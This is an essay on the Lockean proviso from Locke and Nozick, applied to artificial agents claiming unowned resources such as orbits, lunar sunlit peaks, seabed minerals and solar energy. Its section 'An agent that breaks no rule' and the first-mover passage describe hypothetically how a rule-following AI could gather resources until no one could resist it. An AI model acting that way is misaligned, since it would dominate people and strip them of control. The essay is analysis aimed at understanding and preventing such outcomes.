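# The Lockean proviso and the taking of unowned resources by artificial agents

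## Locke's rule for taking what nobody owns

The Lockean proviso is a condition on original appropriation, which means coming to own something that nobody owned before, without anyone's consent. A person may take such a thing only if "enough, and as good" remains for others. The phrase comes from chapter V of the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689), on how private property could have begun. *Lockean Theories of Property* (Widerquist 2010) traces the name to the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) also gave a looser version that requires only that a taking leave nobody worse off. Philosophers have since applied Locke's theory to intellectual property, territorial rights and international law. The proviso also bears on artificial agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through their own choice of actions, because the usual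 bans on force, theft and fraud do not stop such a system from claiming whatever nobody owns.

### Why a first taking needs a justification

Suppose a valley belongs to nobody, and anyone may walk, hunt or plant there. One person then fences an acre and farms it. A neighbour who used to cross that acre freely would now be trespassing. The farmer has placed a new duty on everyone else, including people who have never heard of the valley, without asking any of them. An ordinary sale doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because the buyer and seller both agree to it and everyone else already had a duty to keep off the land. In a first taking, other people lose a freedom, so they can fairly ask what they got for it or why they should put up with the loss.

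Locke set out to explain how people could come to own property "without any express Compact of all the Commoners". Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, the leading writers on natural law in the seventeenth century, had traced private property to an agreement among people, whether spoken or understood. In *The Charitable John Locke* (2009), Forde sets Locke apart from both on this point, but adds that a few earlier writers had also defended a right to property that needs no convention.

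Locke drops the requirement of consent because nobody could ever collect it. A person who picks and eats a wild apple permanently excludes everyone else from it. If the eater first needed the permission of all mankind, Locke writes, "Man had starved, notwithstanding the Plenty God had given him". So there must be some way to make things one's own without asking. Widerquist reports an objection from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that people can meet their need for food if they are free to use what they find, without owning it exclusively. Gopal Sreenivasan, another interpreter of Locke, replies that the starvation argument is meant only to show that a rule of unanimous consent is absurd. If he is right, the positive case for ownership has to come from somewhere else, and Locke looks for it in labour.

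### From the common earth to the private acre

Locke begins from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. This common right has to be weaker than joint ownership. Locke describes joint ownership in a passage on English commons, where the land belongs by law to a parish or a country, and no villager may enclose a piece of it unless all the fellow commoners agree. If mankind owned the whole earth in that way, every taking would need everyone's consent, which Locke calls impossible to get. Widerquist concludes that whatever Locke meant by the original commons, it was "something less than full ownership". In practice, then, the earth starts out unowned, in the sense that it is open to the first taker, and everyone has the same standing to become that taker.

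The next premise is that each person owns his or her own person, and therefore the labour of his or her body. Someone who removes a thing from its natural state has mixed labour with it, and since nobody else has a right to that labour, nobody else has a right to the thing it is now part of. Locke gives the example of a man who eats acorns he gathered under an oak. Nobody denies that the food is his, so Locke asks whether it became his when he digested it, ate it, boiled it, brought it home, or picked it up. He answers that if the first gathering didn't make the acorns his, nothing later could have. The same goes for water once it is in the pitcher, a deer once somebody has killed it, fish from the ocean, and turf that a man's servant has cut, which belongs to the master. The principle also applies to land, where the work is heavier and a person gains as much as he "Tills, Plants, Improves,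 Cultivates, and can use the Product of".

It isn't obvious why mixing labour with a thing should give anyone the whole thing. Widerquist finds at least five possible justifications in the chapter: people own themselves, they need to eat, they deserve a return for their labour, their labour creates nearly all the value of what they take, and their improvements leave more for others. Locke puts labour's share of the value at nine tenths, and for most goods at ninety-nine hundredths. Many authors have replied that adding value should entitle the labourer only to the value added. The farmer made the crop and the drainage, but not the ground. This objection had little force against Locke so long as raw land was worth almost nothing. Where the natural resource is itself valuable, the labourer also gains something that no labour produced, and the people excluded from it have a stronger complaint.

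The proviso is Locke's answer to that complaint. In section 27, he writes that labour gives a title "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". He argues in section 33 that nobody could feel injured by another man's drinking, even a long draught, if a whole river of the same water remained. Someone who leaves as much as another can use "does as good as take nothing at all". The second drinker still has a new duty not to touch the water in the first drinker's cup, but is no worse off for it. What remains must be both enough and as good. A taker who fences the only fertile soil in a valley and leaves a thousand acres of rock has perhaps left enough land, but has not left land that is as good.

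Locke has a second argument that enclosure does no injury. In section 37 he estimates that an acre under cultivation yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying wild, then says the true figure is nearer a hundred. A farmer who lives off ten acres, and would otherwise have needed a hundred, can therefore "be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". In the river case, other people keep access to the same kind of thing that the taker took. Here they may end up with less open land but more food. Locke uses the two arguments together, and both support enclosure while unowned land is plentiful. Once the land runs out, the first rules out further enclosure, but the second may still allow it.

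Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant the proviso as a necessary condition. Waldron takes "at least where" to name one case in which labour certainly gives a title, and Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds this reading compelling. John Simmons, Eric Mack and many others keep to the traditional reading, that the proviso is a necessary condition. Widerquist thinks that if Locke did not intend a proviso, perhaps he should have, since any justification of property is weak without one.

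### Spoilage, money and charity

Locke put more emphasis on a different limit. A person may take only as much as he can use "to any advantage of life before it spoils", and anything beyond that belongs to others. For Locke, a man who lets venison rot has invaded his neighbour's share, even if deer are plentiful. If the grass on enclosed ground rots where it stands, anybody else may take over the plot. Widerquist notes that, according to several authors, the ban on waste could serve as an argument for dispossessing peasants and Native Americans, because by Locke's standards they were wasting land that British proprietors would farm more intensively.

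While people live on perishable things, the spoilage limit keeps holdings small almost by itself, because nobody gains from a heap of rotting plums. Money changes this. In Locke's example, a man swaps plums that would rot within a week for nuts that keep a year, then trades the nuts for a piece of metal because he likes its colour. He has wasted nothing, and he may keep as much metal as he likes for life, since on Locke's account a man oversteps by letting things perish uselessly, not merely by owning a lot. Once his neighbours will accept the metal as payment, he has a reason to farm far more land than his family needs for food, sell the surplus, and store the proceeds in a form that never decays. Locke argues that without money, that reason disappears, and that nobody would bother to enlarge a farm on an island with a hundred families, vastly more good land than they need, and nothing durable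 and scarce enough to serve as money.

The spoilage rule still applies on paper (a landowner may not let the harvest rot), but it no longer limits the size of anyone's holdings. Locke accepted this, arguing that by agreeing to value gold and silver, people had tacitly consented to "disproportionate and unequal Possession of the Earth". In *Hunger, Need, and the Boundaries of Lockean Property*, Dick describes two influential readings of this argument. C. B. Macpherson thought that Locke had founded property on natural law and then removed every limit that natural law placed on it. Mack agrees that money stops the spoilage rule from capping wealth, and holds that the proviso will almost always be satisfied too, because a commercial economy offers so many more opportunities, even to people with no access to raw materials.

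Locke also recognizes a duty of charity in section 42 of the *First Treatise*, where he calls it a sin for a wealthy man to let his brother die when he could save him with what he has to spare. Chapter V of the *Second Treatise* contains no such statement. Forde explains the omission by arguing that Locke's morality has tiers, and that the property chapter deals with justice, while charity is a separate and more demanding standard. Dick gives the duty much more force, arguing that property rights exist under Locke's fundamental law of nature, which commands the preservation of mankind, and can't override it. On Dick's reading, nobody may keep a surplus that could save a life.

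On Dick's reading, the duty of charity would require a great deal of owners in a world with hungry people in it. But Dick grants that once privation threatens no one's life, holdings may in principle grow without limit. An owner who kept everyone fed and took everything else would satisfy the duty of charity, and could satisfy the spoilage rule by holding money or durable goods. The proviso is the only rule in Locke's chapter that might forbid such an owner to go on taking.

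### An agent that breaks no rule

That owner began as a philosopher's example, but a natural way to make an artificial agent behave well would produce something close to it. The method is to give the agent side constraints, which are rules that forbid certain acts whatever good they would bring and leave all other acts open. An agent with the goal of reducing theft might steal one key to prevent five burglaries, whereas an agent under a side constraint against theft leaves the key alone and then does as it likes within the rules. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down everything that is good in the world, only a short list of things the agent must never do. The list that comes to mind first forbids force, theft and fraud, which is where most legal systems start.

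That list doesn't rule out taking unowned resources. Theft requires an owner, and fraud and force require a victim, but the first to reach an unclaimed resource may meet nobody. An agent could therefore take one unowned thing after another until none remained, without committing a forbidden act. If others recognise its claims, or those of its principal (the person, company or state it acts for), the same constraints then protect those claims, as they did for the farmer's fence, but on a scale no farmer could manage. Anyone who uses what was free the day before is now a thief, and the agent may be entitled to stop them.

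In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, written mostly in 2023, William D'Alessandro argues that an agent that follows moral rules need not be safe. The paper concerns deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions instead of on good results. Many deontological rules forbid harm, but D'Alessandro argues that this caution can itself lead to disaster. If avoiding harm counts for much more than giving benefits, an agent may conclude that it is wrong to have children, since every life contains some pain, and then look for permitted ways to prevent births. In a footnote, D'Alessandro raises the possibility that the agent permissibly acquires a large share of the resources that civilisation depends on and refuses to sell them at prices people can afford. Theories based on self-ownership and property have a similar weakness, because they face the old problem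 of the monopolist who appropriates all of something vital. Many libertarians would curtail property rights in such a case, but D'Alessandro finds it unclear which principle would block the catastrophe and still protect a robust right of self-ownership. The argument is about what certain rules permit and doesn't show that any existing system reasons this way, and D'Alessandro says that the outcome depends on how the agent understands harm and coercion. An agent with ordinary aims could also have reason to make the same acquisitions, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials or space.

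The proviso is the traditional candidate for the missing principle. It can take the form of a side constraint ("take nothing unowned unless enough, and as good, remains"), so adding it wouldn't require the agent to work for anybody's benefit. It is harder to say whether the proviso would hold, because Locke relied on facts about human beings that machines may not share. In section 36 he writes that no man's labour could "subdue, or appropriate all" and that no man's enjoyment could consume more than a small part. People stop when they are tired or full. An agent that can run many copies of itself and can always use more electricity has no comparable stopping point.

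The hardest case is a first mover, a party that can start claiming some kind of resource before others can. Suppose an agent in that position obeys every constraint on the list, pays for whatever already has an owner, and leaves everybody at least as comfortable as before. Suppose its claims also give it dominance, a lead in resources so large that all the others together could not resist its decisions. Nobody has lost anything they owned, but it is still a question whether the agent has left them enough, and as good.

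## Which resources that machines need are unowned

The proviso matters more for some resources than for others, because a first mover can take only what is free to take. If a thing is unowned, the proviso applies directly. If it has an owner, anyone who wants it must get it from that owner, so no first taking occurs. If everybody owns it together, as a parish owns its common in Locke's example, a person who takes part of it without the others' consent has taken their property, even if plenty remains.

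The same act can therefore be innocent or wrongful depending on how one classifies the resource. Suppose a machine bound only by a side constraint against theft digs ice out of a crater on the Moon. If the ice is unowned, the constraint doesn't apply, and only a proviso could restrict the digging. If the ice belongs to mankind, the digging is theft unless somebody with authority to act for mankind has allowed it.

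There are also things that nobody may legally own but anyone may use, such as the high seas, where any ship may sail but nobody may claim a part. A user who never leaves such a place can still keep others out about as well as an owner can, and whatever a user takes away is no longer available to anyone else. A proviso that applied only to formal claims of ownership would cover neither case.

### What a machine has to buy

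An artificial agent needs chips, a building to house them, electricity, and land for the building and the power plant. On Earth, nearly all of these have owners. Chips belong to whoever bought them, and companies sell grid power. Nearly all dry land lies within some state's territory, and the state generally owns whatever land no private person does. Antarctica is the large exception, but the Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims there and a 1991 protocol banned mining.

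An agent that wanted more of these things would have to get them through its principal, by purchase or lease. A company could come to own half the world's chips this way without appropriating anything unowned. Unless the proviso somehow still applies to raw materials after every later sale, it would not restrict such a company, however large it grew.

Buying has limits, since sellers can refuse or raise their prices and governments can withhold permits. Those limits are part of the case for putting data centres in space. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has predicted that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reviews such claims and finds that the main argument for orbital data centres is the cost of energy, because solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and more constant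 sunlight than panels on Earth. Orbital data centres also don't currently face the same permitting and regulatory delays. Many of those delays exist because other people have a say over the land, the power lines or the neighbourhood, and orbit has no landowner whose permission is needed.

The sunlight that falls on a roof goes with the roof, but the sunlight that misses the Earth is unowned, and almost all of it goes unused. A collector in space reduces other people's supply only where it casts a shadow. For now, taking this light is like drinking from Locke's river, where one person's long draught leaves as much for everyone else. Good places to collect the light are much scarcer than the light itself.

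### The Moon and asteroids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. Under Article I, all states are free to explore and use outer space and to reach every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Under Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", and a state cannot acquire any part of it by occupying or using it.

Lawyers disagree about whether this makes space a common possession. Martinez and Johnson argue in *Is space a Global Common?* (2026) that it doesn't, because the treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" describes the exploration and use of space, not space itself. On their reading, nobody owns the Moon, not even mankind as a whole, but each state is free to go there and use it. This reading fits the text and resembles Locke's original commons, except that Locke's farmer could turn a piece of the commons into a private field, and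 Article II bars states from taking that step.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes the opposite view. Under its Article 11, the Moon and its natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind", and the parties promise to set up an international regime for exploiting them once exploitation is about to become feasible. They have not yet done so. Martinez and Johnson count 17 parties since Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China have never ratified it. Martinez and Johnson also cite work by Pic and colleagues, who found that references to commons principles in many countries' space cooperation agreements become rarer as income per head rises. That correlation can have several causes, but a country that expects to arrive early has an obvious reason to prefer a rule that lets it take resources without permission.

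The Outer Space Treaty leaves unclear who owns a resource after a miner has dug it up, and national laws have filled that gap. The first was the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. It allows American citizens to recover space resources commercially, under government authorisation and supervision, but it also disclaims US sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights over any celestial body (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed space resource laws of their own. In 2020 President Donald Trump issued an executive order stating that the United States does not regard outer space as a global commons.

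Under the American position, a miner may own the resources they extract, as Locke's gatherer owns the acorns he picks up, but not the land they came from. Most legal opinion seems to be moving that way. *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su 2022) concludes that the ban on appropriation doesn't extend to exploiting resources, and that states increasingly treat exploitation as part of the freedom to use space. Su would still forbid anyone to own resources that remain in the ground. Su applies similar reasoning to the high seas, where the freedom to fish would be meaningless if someone could own fish that hadn't been caught.

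The distinction between taking resources from land and appropriating the land itself works well while resources are plentiful relative to the number of takers, but it doesn't limit how much any one of them may take. A mining company that removes all the ice from a crater hasn't appropriated the crater, but it has left others little reason to go there. The Lockean proviso would set such a limit, and existing rules contain little like it.

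The Artemis Accords don't supply one either. Eight countries, led by the United States, launched these principles for civil space activity in 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and accept that operators may set up temporary safety zones around their work. By July 2026 the Accords had 70 signatories, according to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon* (2026). The Accords are not a treaty, and China and Russia have declined to sign.

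A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has been trying since 2021 to find principles that all these states could accept. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, separates the provisions on which members broadly agreed from those on which they did not. The statement that extraction is not appropriation was among the disputed provisions. It remained in the next draft, to which Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) responded.

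Two provisions in the draft resemble Locke's proviso. One, in the part with broad agreement, requires states to give due regard to the interests of countries that cannot yet take part in space resource activities but may wish to later. It does not specify what must be left for them. The other, in the disputed part, requires states to "avoid depletion of space resources located at an area" on a celestial body. This provision is more exact and may be stricter than the proviso, which would allow a miner to empty one small deposit if equally good deposits remained elsewhere.

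The draft might not cover the resources that machines need most. Its definition of space resources includes minerals, water and gases, but bracketed wording, which the members had not settled, would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. If that exclusion were adopted, an agent could fill the best orbits with solar panels and still obey every principle in the document about taking resources.

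In April 2026 Freeland told the committee's Legal Subcommittee that a consolidated draft would go out by early September and that the group would meet up to six more times, starting on 24 September. The aim is consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). The principles would be recommendations, so a state that disliked them could go on licensing its own companies.

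### The ocean floor

States went further towards common ownership on the deep seabed, the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants to mine them needs a contract with the Authority, no matter how little it would take or how much would remain.

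Before the convention, it was less clear whether anyone could claim the deep seabed. In the 1970s the company Deepsea Ventures issued a notice of discovery and claimed exclusive mining rights, much as a gold prospector would stake a claim. The UN General Assembly had already resolved in 1969 that, until an international regime existed, states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed and no claim to it should be recognized.

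The United States never joined the convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas and disclaims any US ownership of the seabed, as Congress later did for the Moon. The US government was still extending exploration licences under the act in 2017, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits. Metal on the ocean floor therefore belongs to mankind under the convention but to nobody under US law. A machine with a rule against stealing would also need a rule about which law of ownership to follow, and its principal might strongly prefer one of them.

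### Orbits, frequencies and a million data centres

Companies are claiming orbits and radio frequencies faster than any other unowned resources. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, mostly works on a first-come basis. A state files for a planned satellite network, and states that file later must avoid interfering with it. National regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States, license the companies. Because the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, an artificial agent could lawfully reach orbit only through a principal with a licence.

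An early claim lapses if the claimant doesn't use it. The FCC makes operators launch within a set period so that they can't hold unused frequencies that others want. In June 2026, as Stan reported in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (2026), the FCC excused Amazon from a deadline for launching 1,616 satellites but took away its spectrum priority until March 2028. SpaceX, a competitor, had opposed the extension. The launch requirement is close to Locke's rule against letting enclosed land go to waste. It has the same weakness, because an operator who launches everything on time may keep everything it claimed.

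The largest claim so far is SpaceX's application, filed on 30 January 2026, to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. According to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* (2026), SpaceX has merged with Musk's AI company xAI, so the company that would launch the satellites also builds the kind of system that would run on them. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the project as a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". Nobody is close to doing that, but if one party ever did, the comparison with Locke's river would fail, because no sunlight would be left for anyone else.

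Other companies have smaller plans. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, listed nine projects in May, of which these are the six largest:

| Operator | Country | Satellites planned | Planned orbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | US | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km, sun-synchronous and at 30 degrees to the equator |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk |
| Blue Origin | US | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous |
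| Cowboy Space | US | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km, some dawn-dusk |
| Google and Planet | US | 81 | about 650 km, dawn-dusk |

A dawn-dusk orbit, one of a narrow band of sun-synchronous orbits, follows the line between day and night, so a satellite's panels stay in sunlight almost all the time. Nearly everyone on the list wants to be in it or close to it. SpaceX's plan is about six times the size of all the others put together. About 15,000 active satellites of every kind were in orbit when Shi and Christensen wrote.

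The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that it was the only American application of its type to have been approved by then. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". SpaceX can hold its place in the queue for seven years with nothing in orbit, because its first satellite doesn't have to be working until November 2033. A tenth of the total must be working by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, although Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says that the authorisation doesn't specify whether the company has to launch all million.

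The FCC gave SpaceX very limited rights to radio spectrum for its orbital data centers. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (2026) reports that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use two radio frequency bands only for backup and emergencies. SpaceX must coordinate with existing and future operators in those bands, can't claim protection from their interference, and must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. A later operator that wanted the same frequencies would be about as well off as before the authorization.

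Shi and Christensen, of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, point out that the ITU and the FCC concentrate on radio interference. Their procedures may not deal properly with physical crowding in orbit or with access to it, least of all for systems that use lasers. Shi and Christensen warn that approving constellations of this size without thorough analysis could restrict access for current and future operators. Though they don't use Locke's terms, their concern is whether enough, and as good, remains. Answering that would take an estimate of how many satellites can safely share the useful orbits, which a first-come queue for frequencies doesn't require anyone to produce.

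Most of these satellites may never fly. A commentary on CircleID, an internet policy site, refers to "paper satellites" that exist only in filings, and SpaceX's own IPO documents describe the technology as complex and unproven. If most never fly, the harm to others would be smaller and would mostly be delay. The approval still shows how few people have to agree to a very large claim. One national regulator approved a constellation that would pass over every country on Earth, and it treated the effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction.

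### A square kilometre of constant sunlight

Places on the Moon with near-constant sunlight are even scarcer than the dawn-dusk orbits. The Moon's axis is almost upright relative to the Sun, so a few ridges and crater rims near the poles are sunlit nearly all the time. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) estimate that these places cover about one square kilometre of the Moon's roughly 38 million. Near the south pole, the well-lit patches are only a few hundred square metres each. A mast would make more area usable, since ten metres above the ground one region of 200 by 500 metres gets sunlight more than 90 per cent of the time.

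The Moon's sunlit peaks are valuable because night elsewhere on the Moon lasts about two weeks, and a machine there has to survive it on batteries. Some of the peaks are close to craters that never get sunlight and may hold water ice. Such craters cover thousands of square kilometres, so anyone who wants both ice and power will run short of sunlit ground first. Elvis and colleagues write that a single country or company could occupy all of the peaks.

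Article II of the Outer Space Treaty ought to prevent that, but Elvis and colleagues devised a thought experiment to show how an occupier might get round it. A small rover lays a wire a hundred metres long on one of the ridges. The wire is a radio telescope for watching the Sun without interruption, which is a legitimate scientific use of the site. Article XII requires stations and equipment on the Moon to be open to visitors from other states, but visitors must give notice and take precautions to avoid interfering with normal operations. Any visitor's electrical equipment would spoil the telescope's data, and a rover might knock down the posts that hold up the wire, so nobody could visit without breaking that rule. The state that laid the wire could therefore keep others away without claiming sovereignty or title, by asking them to respect a duty they already have. Other states could request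 consultations under Article IX, but the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute if the talks fail.

As Elvis and colleagues point out, the example doesn't depend on any theory of how people come to own things. No one mixes labour with the ridge or claims to own it. A proviso that applied only to claims of ownership would therefore not cover this case, and a designer who wanted to restrain a machine on the Moon would have to base the rule on whether the machine keeps others out. The safety zones in the Artemis Accords could also keep others away from the area around a solar plant or a mine, although the signatories intend the zones to be temporary.

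Taking all the peaks would clearly violate a proviso with that wider scope. The occupier would leave more than 99.99 per cent of the Moon, which is enough ground, but none of it would be as good. The case of the orbits is less clear, because dawn-dusk orbits come at many altitudes and nobody has shown at what point they would be full.

Elvis and colleagues compare the first occupier to guests with fast cars who reach a party early and claim all the food. They suggest time-limited licences, perhaps with compensation for the states that miss out. They also raise the objection that a country with no lunar programme can't use the peaks anyway, so the first occupier does it no harm that would call for compensation. They answer that the treaty makes the Moon the province of all mankind, but if Martinez and Johnson are right about that phrase, it gives such a country a freedom to use the Moon and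 not a share in it. The country may have a better complaint later. If it builds its first lander in 2050 and finds every peak occupied, it will have lost an opportunity it would have had if nobody had come. Whether that makes it worse off depends on the baseline.

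## Leaving others no worse off

The worse-off reading of the proviso allows any taking that leaves nobody below the baseline. Its best-known statement is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a libertarian, wanted to show that very unequal holdings can be just if people acquired them in the right way, but he doubted Locke's claim that labour turns unowned things into property. He asks whether pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice, and how much of Mars an astronaut would own after clearing one spot on it.

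Nozick therefore focuses on how a taking affects other people. Someone who takes a grain of sand from Coney Island stops everyone else from using that grain, but leaves them plenty of others. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, rejects most of Nozick's conclusions but agrees with him here. Locke's drinker may take water from the river because doing so leaves nobody worse off, not because swallowing it is labour.

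### The last taker and the first

If the proviso is strict enough, it seems to rule out all appropriation. Suppose Z is the first person to find no land left worth taking. Y took the last plot and left Z without enough and as good, so Y broke the proviso. But X, who took the plot before that, left Y with no permissible taking, so X broke the proviso too. The same reasoning runs back to A, who fenced the first plot when all other land was still free, so if anyone is ever left without enough and as good, no earlier taking gave a permanent title.

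Nozick thinks this argument moves too fast, because a taking can worsen someone's position in two ways. The person may lose the chance to benefit from appropriating something, or may lose the free use of something they used before. A stringent proviso counts both losses unless something makes up for them. A weaker one counts only the loss of use, and under it the argument fails at its first step. Z can no longer appropriate anything, but if Z can still graze animals and gather wood on the land that remains open, Y has not wronged Z. Nozick adds that crowding on the remaining land could make people worse off, so takers might have to stop well before the open land was gone.

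Nozick's own proviso resembles the weaker version. Taking an unowned thing gives no permanent title to it if people who are no longer free to use it are left worse off. Losing the chance to appropriate something doesn't count as being made worse off, and neither does losing business to a competitor. For example, a potter who digs unowned clay and undercuts another potter owes the rival nothing.

A taker who would otherwise break this condition may still go ahead, even without the others' consent, by compensating them enough to leave them no worse off. Cohen gives the example of someone who encloses a public beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If all the visitors would rather pay a dollar for the clean beach than use the dirty one free, the enclosure meets the condition. Compensation is due only to people who lose on balance. The French socialist Charles Fourier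 held that civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick answers that it would owe this only to those, if any, for whom civilisation was a net loss.

Nozick's theory depends on compensation more than he acknowledges. As Cohen points out, a flat ban on taking away others' free use of resources would forbid anyone to enclose the last common land while some people owned nothing, but Nozick wants to defend societies where this has happened.

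### Three people on a plateau

Suppose nobody owns a plateau that yields 100 units of sunlight. Three people live there and draw 10 units each with their own panels, so 70 units go unused. A machine then encloses 90 units and sells power. Each of the three is now as well off as 12 units would have made them before, counting the power they buy, what they pay for it and the 10 units still open to them all. They have lost most of their free light but gained more than they lost, so the taking satisfies the proviso.

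The machine could have enclosed 70 units without selling anything, because the three would still have had the 30 units they were using. Enclosing those 70 units would have taken away only their chance to expand. An equal division of the plateau would have given each person about 33 units, but that possibility has no weight under Nozick's proviso. Only the last 20 units that the machine encloses cut into what the three were using, so only those require compensation.

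The machine also decides how much of the gain to share. It could raise its prices until each person was back at the equivalent of 10 units, and the taking would still satisfy the proviso.

### The shadow over later use

The proviso still applies after the taking. Nozick writes that every title to property includes the proviso's "historical shadow", which limits how the owner may later use or transfer the property. A person may not appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same restriction applies if he took one water hole among many and all the others later dried up through no fault of his. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

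Nozick thinks these owners' title never included a right to shut people out in an emergency, so the emergency doesn't override their rights. This is convenient for an agent under side constraints, because the agent would never have to weigh a property rule against a drowning man's life.

If the machine on the plateau stops selling power, the three people have to share the 10 open units, so they fall to about 3.3 units each and the proviso's shadow applies. The machine could satisfy the proviso without selling again, either by reopening 20 of its 90 units or by giving each person about 6.7 units' worth of power. It could do as it liked with the remaining 70.

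The proviso also limits purchases. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may appropriate some of it and buy the rest. So the proviso could in principle restrict a company that bought up the world's chips, but it would restrict the company very little in practice, because the baseline is what people could have done with the raw materials if those had stayed open to all, and hardly anyone can do much with sand and copper ore.

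Nozick expected the rule on purchases to almost never take effect, because the price of the remaining supply rises as one buyer's share grows. As an exception, he imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each sells believing the others still have plenty. This would be hard for a person to arrange but much easier for software that can negotiate with thousands of sellers in the same minute.

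Many small holdings can also do as much damage together as one large one. Suppose nine machines enclose 10 units each. The first seven leave the three people no worse off, the eighth cuts them to about 6.7 units each, and the ninth to 3.3. The last two machines did nothing that the first seven hadn't done, which counts against making them alone pay compensation. *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso*, a paper in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, discusses two owners who together push a third person below the baseline, though neither would have done so alone. It argues that anyone, even a stranger, may pay the compensation, but that both holdings are unjust until somebody does. Every contributor therefore has a reason to get the compensation paid, but also a reason to wait for another to pay it. Nine copies of one machine might resolve this problem better than nine strangers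 would.

### Worse off than what?

So far the baseline has been 10 units, which is what each person drew while the plateau was open. Nozick never settles on a baseline. He asks, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" and says the matter needs more investigation than he can give it. A few pages later he is confident that the baseline is very low compared with what a society with private property produces, so the proviso would matter only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. Cohen wonders how the two remarks fit together.

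The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on the plateau. In the table below, only the first figure comes from the original case. The others are suppositions explained in the following paragraphs.

| Baseline | What each person would have | Does 12 each pass? | Does 3.3 each pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plateau stays open | 10 | Yes | No |
| Nobody has ever owned anything | 1 | Yes | Yes |
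| One of the three encloses the plateau first | 12 for two of them, far more for the owner | Not for the person who would have been the owner | No |
| The three manage it together and hire the machine | 20 | No | No |
| The machine never comes, and dust covers the plateau | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are rival readings of Nozick. One compares people's situation with a world in which this particular thing stayed unowned. The other compares it with a world that never had private ownership, where the three would have no panels and might get the equivalent of one unit each by drying food in the sun. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that Nozick meant the latter, because he defends private property as a whole system, predicts that markets will almost never violate the proviso, and only gives examples of things people need to survive, not emeralds or beautiful beaches.

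The paper also borrows a case from the philosopher Joachim Wündisch, in which a newcomer claims a forest, starts logging and drives down the price of timber. The established loggers would be better off if the newcomer had left the forest alone, but it would be odd to say the newcomer owes them compensation. This argument is weaker than the others, because Nozick already excludes losses from competition. One can take the forest staying open as the baseline and still count only what people lose by no longer being able to use it.

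If the paper is right about Nozick, the machine is allowed to switch off the power and leave. At 3.3 units each, the three would still be better off than people in a world without property, so the proviso's shadow would never restrict the machine. This is hard to reconcile with the water hole case, where a thirsty traveller complains of losing water that was free to drink. That complaint is not answered by pointing out that the traveller owns boots and a compass that a world without property would never have produced. The comparison is also difficult because, as the paper acknowledges, history would have gone so differently without property that nobody now alive would exist. The paper proposes comparing each person with someone sufficiently similar in the other world, which is workable but requires us to imagine a lot.

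If the baseline is a plateau that stays open, it isn't fixed at 10 units either. If the three would have bought better panels and been drawing 25 units each by 2050, a machine that still leaves them at 12 that year has made them worse off.

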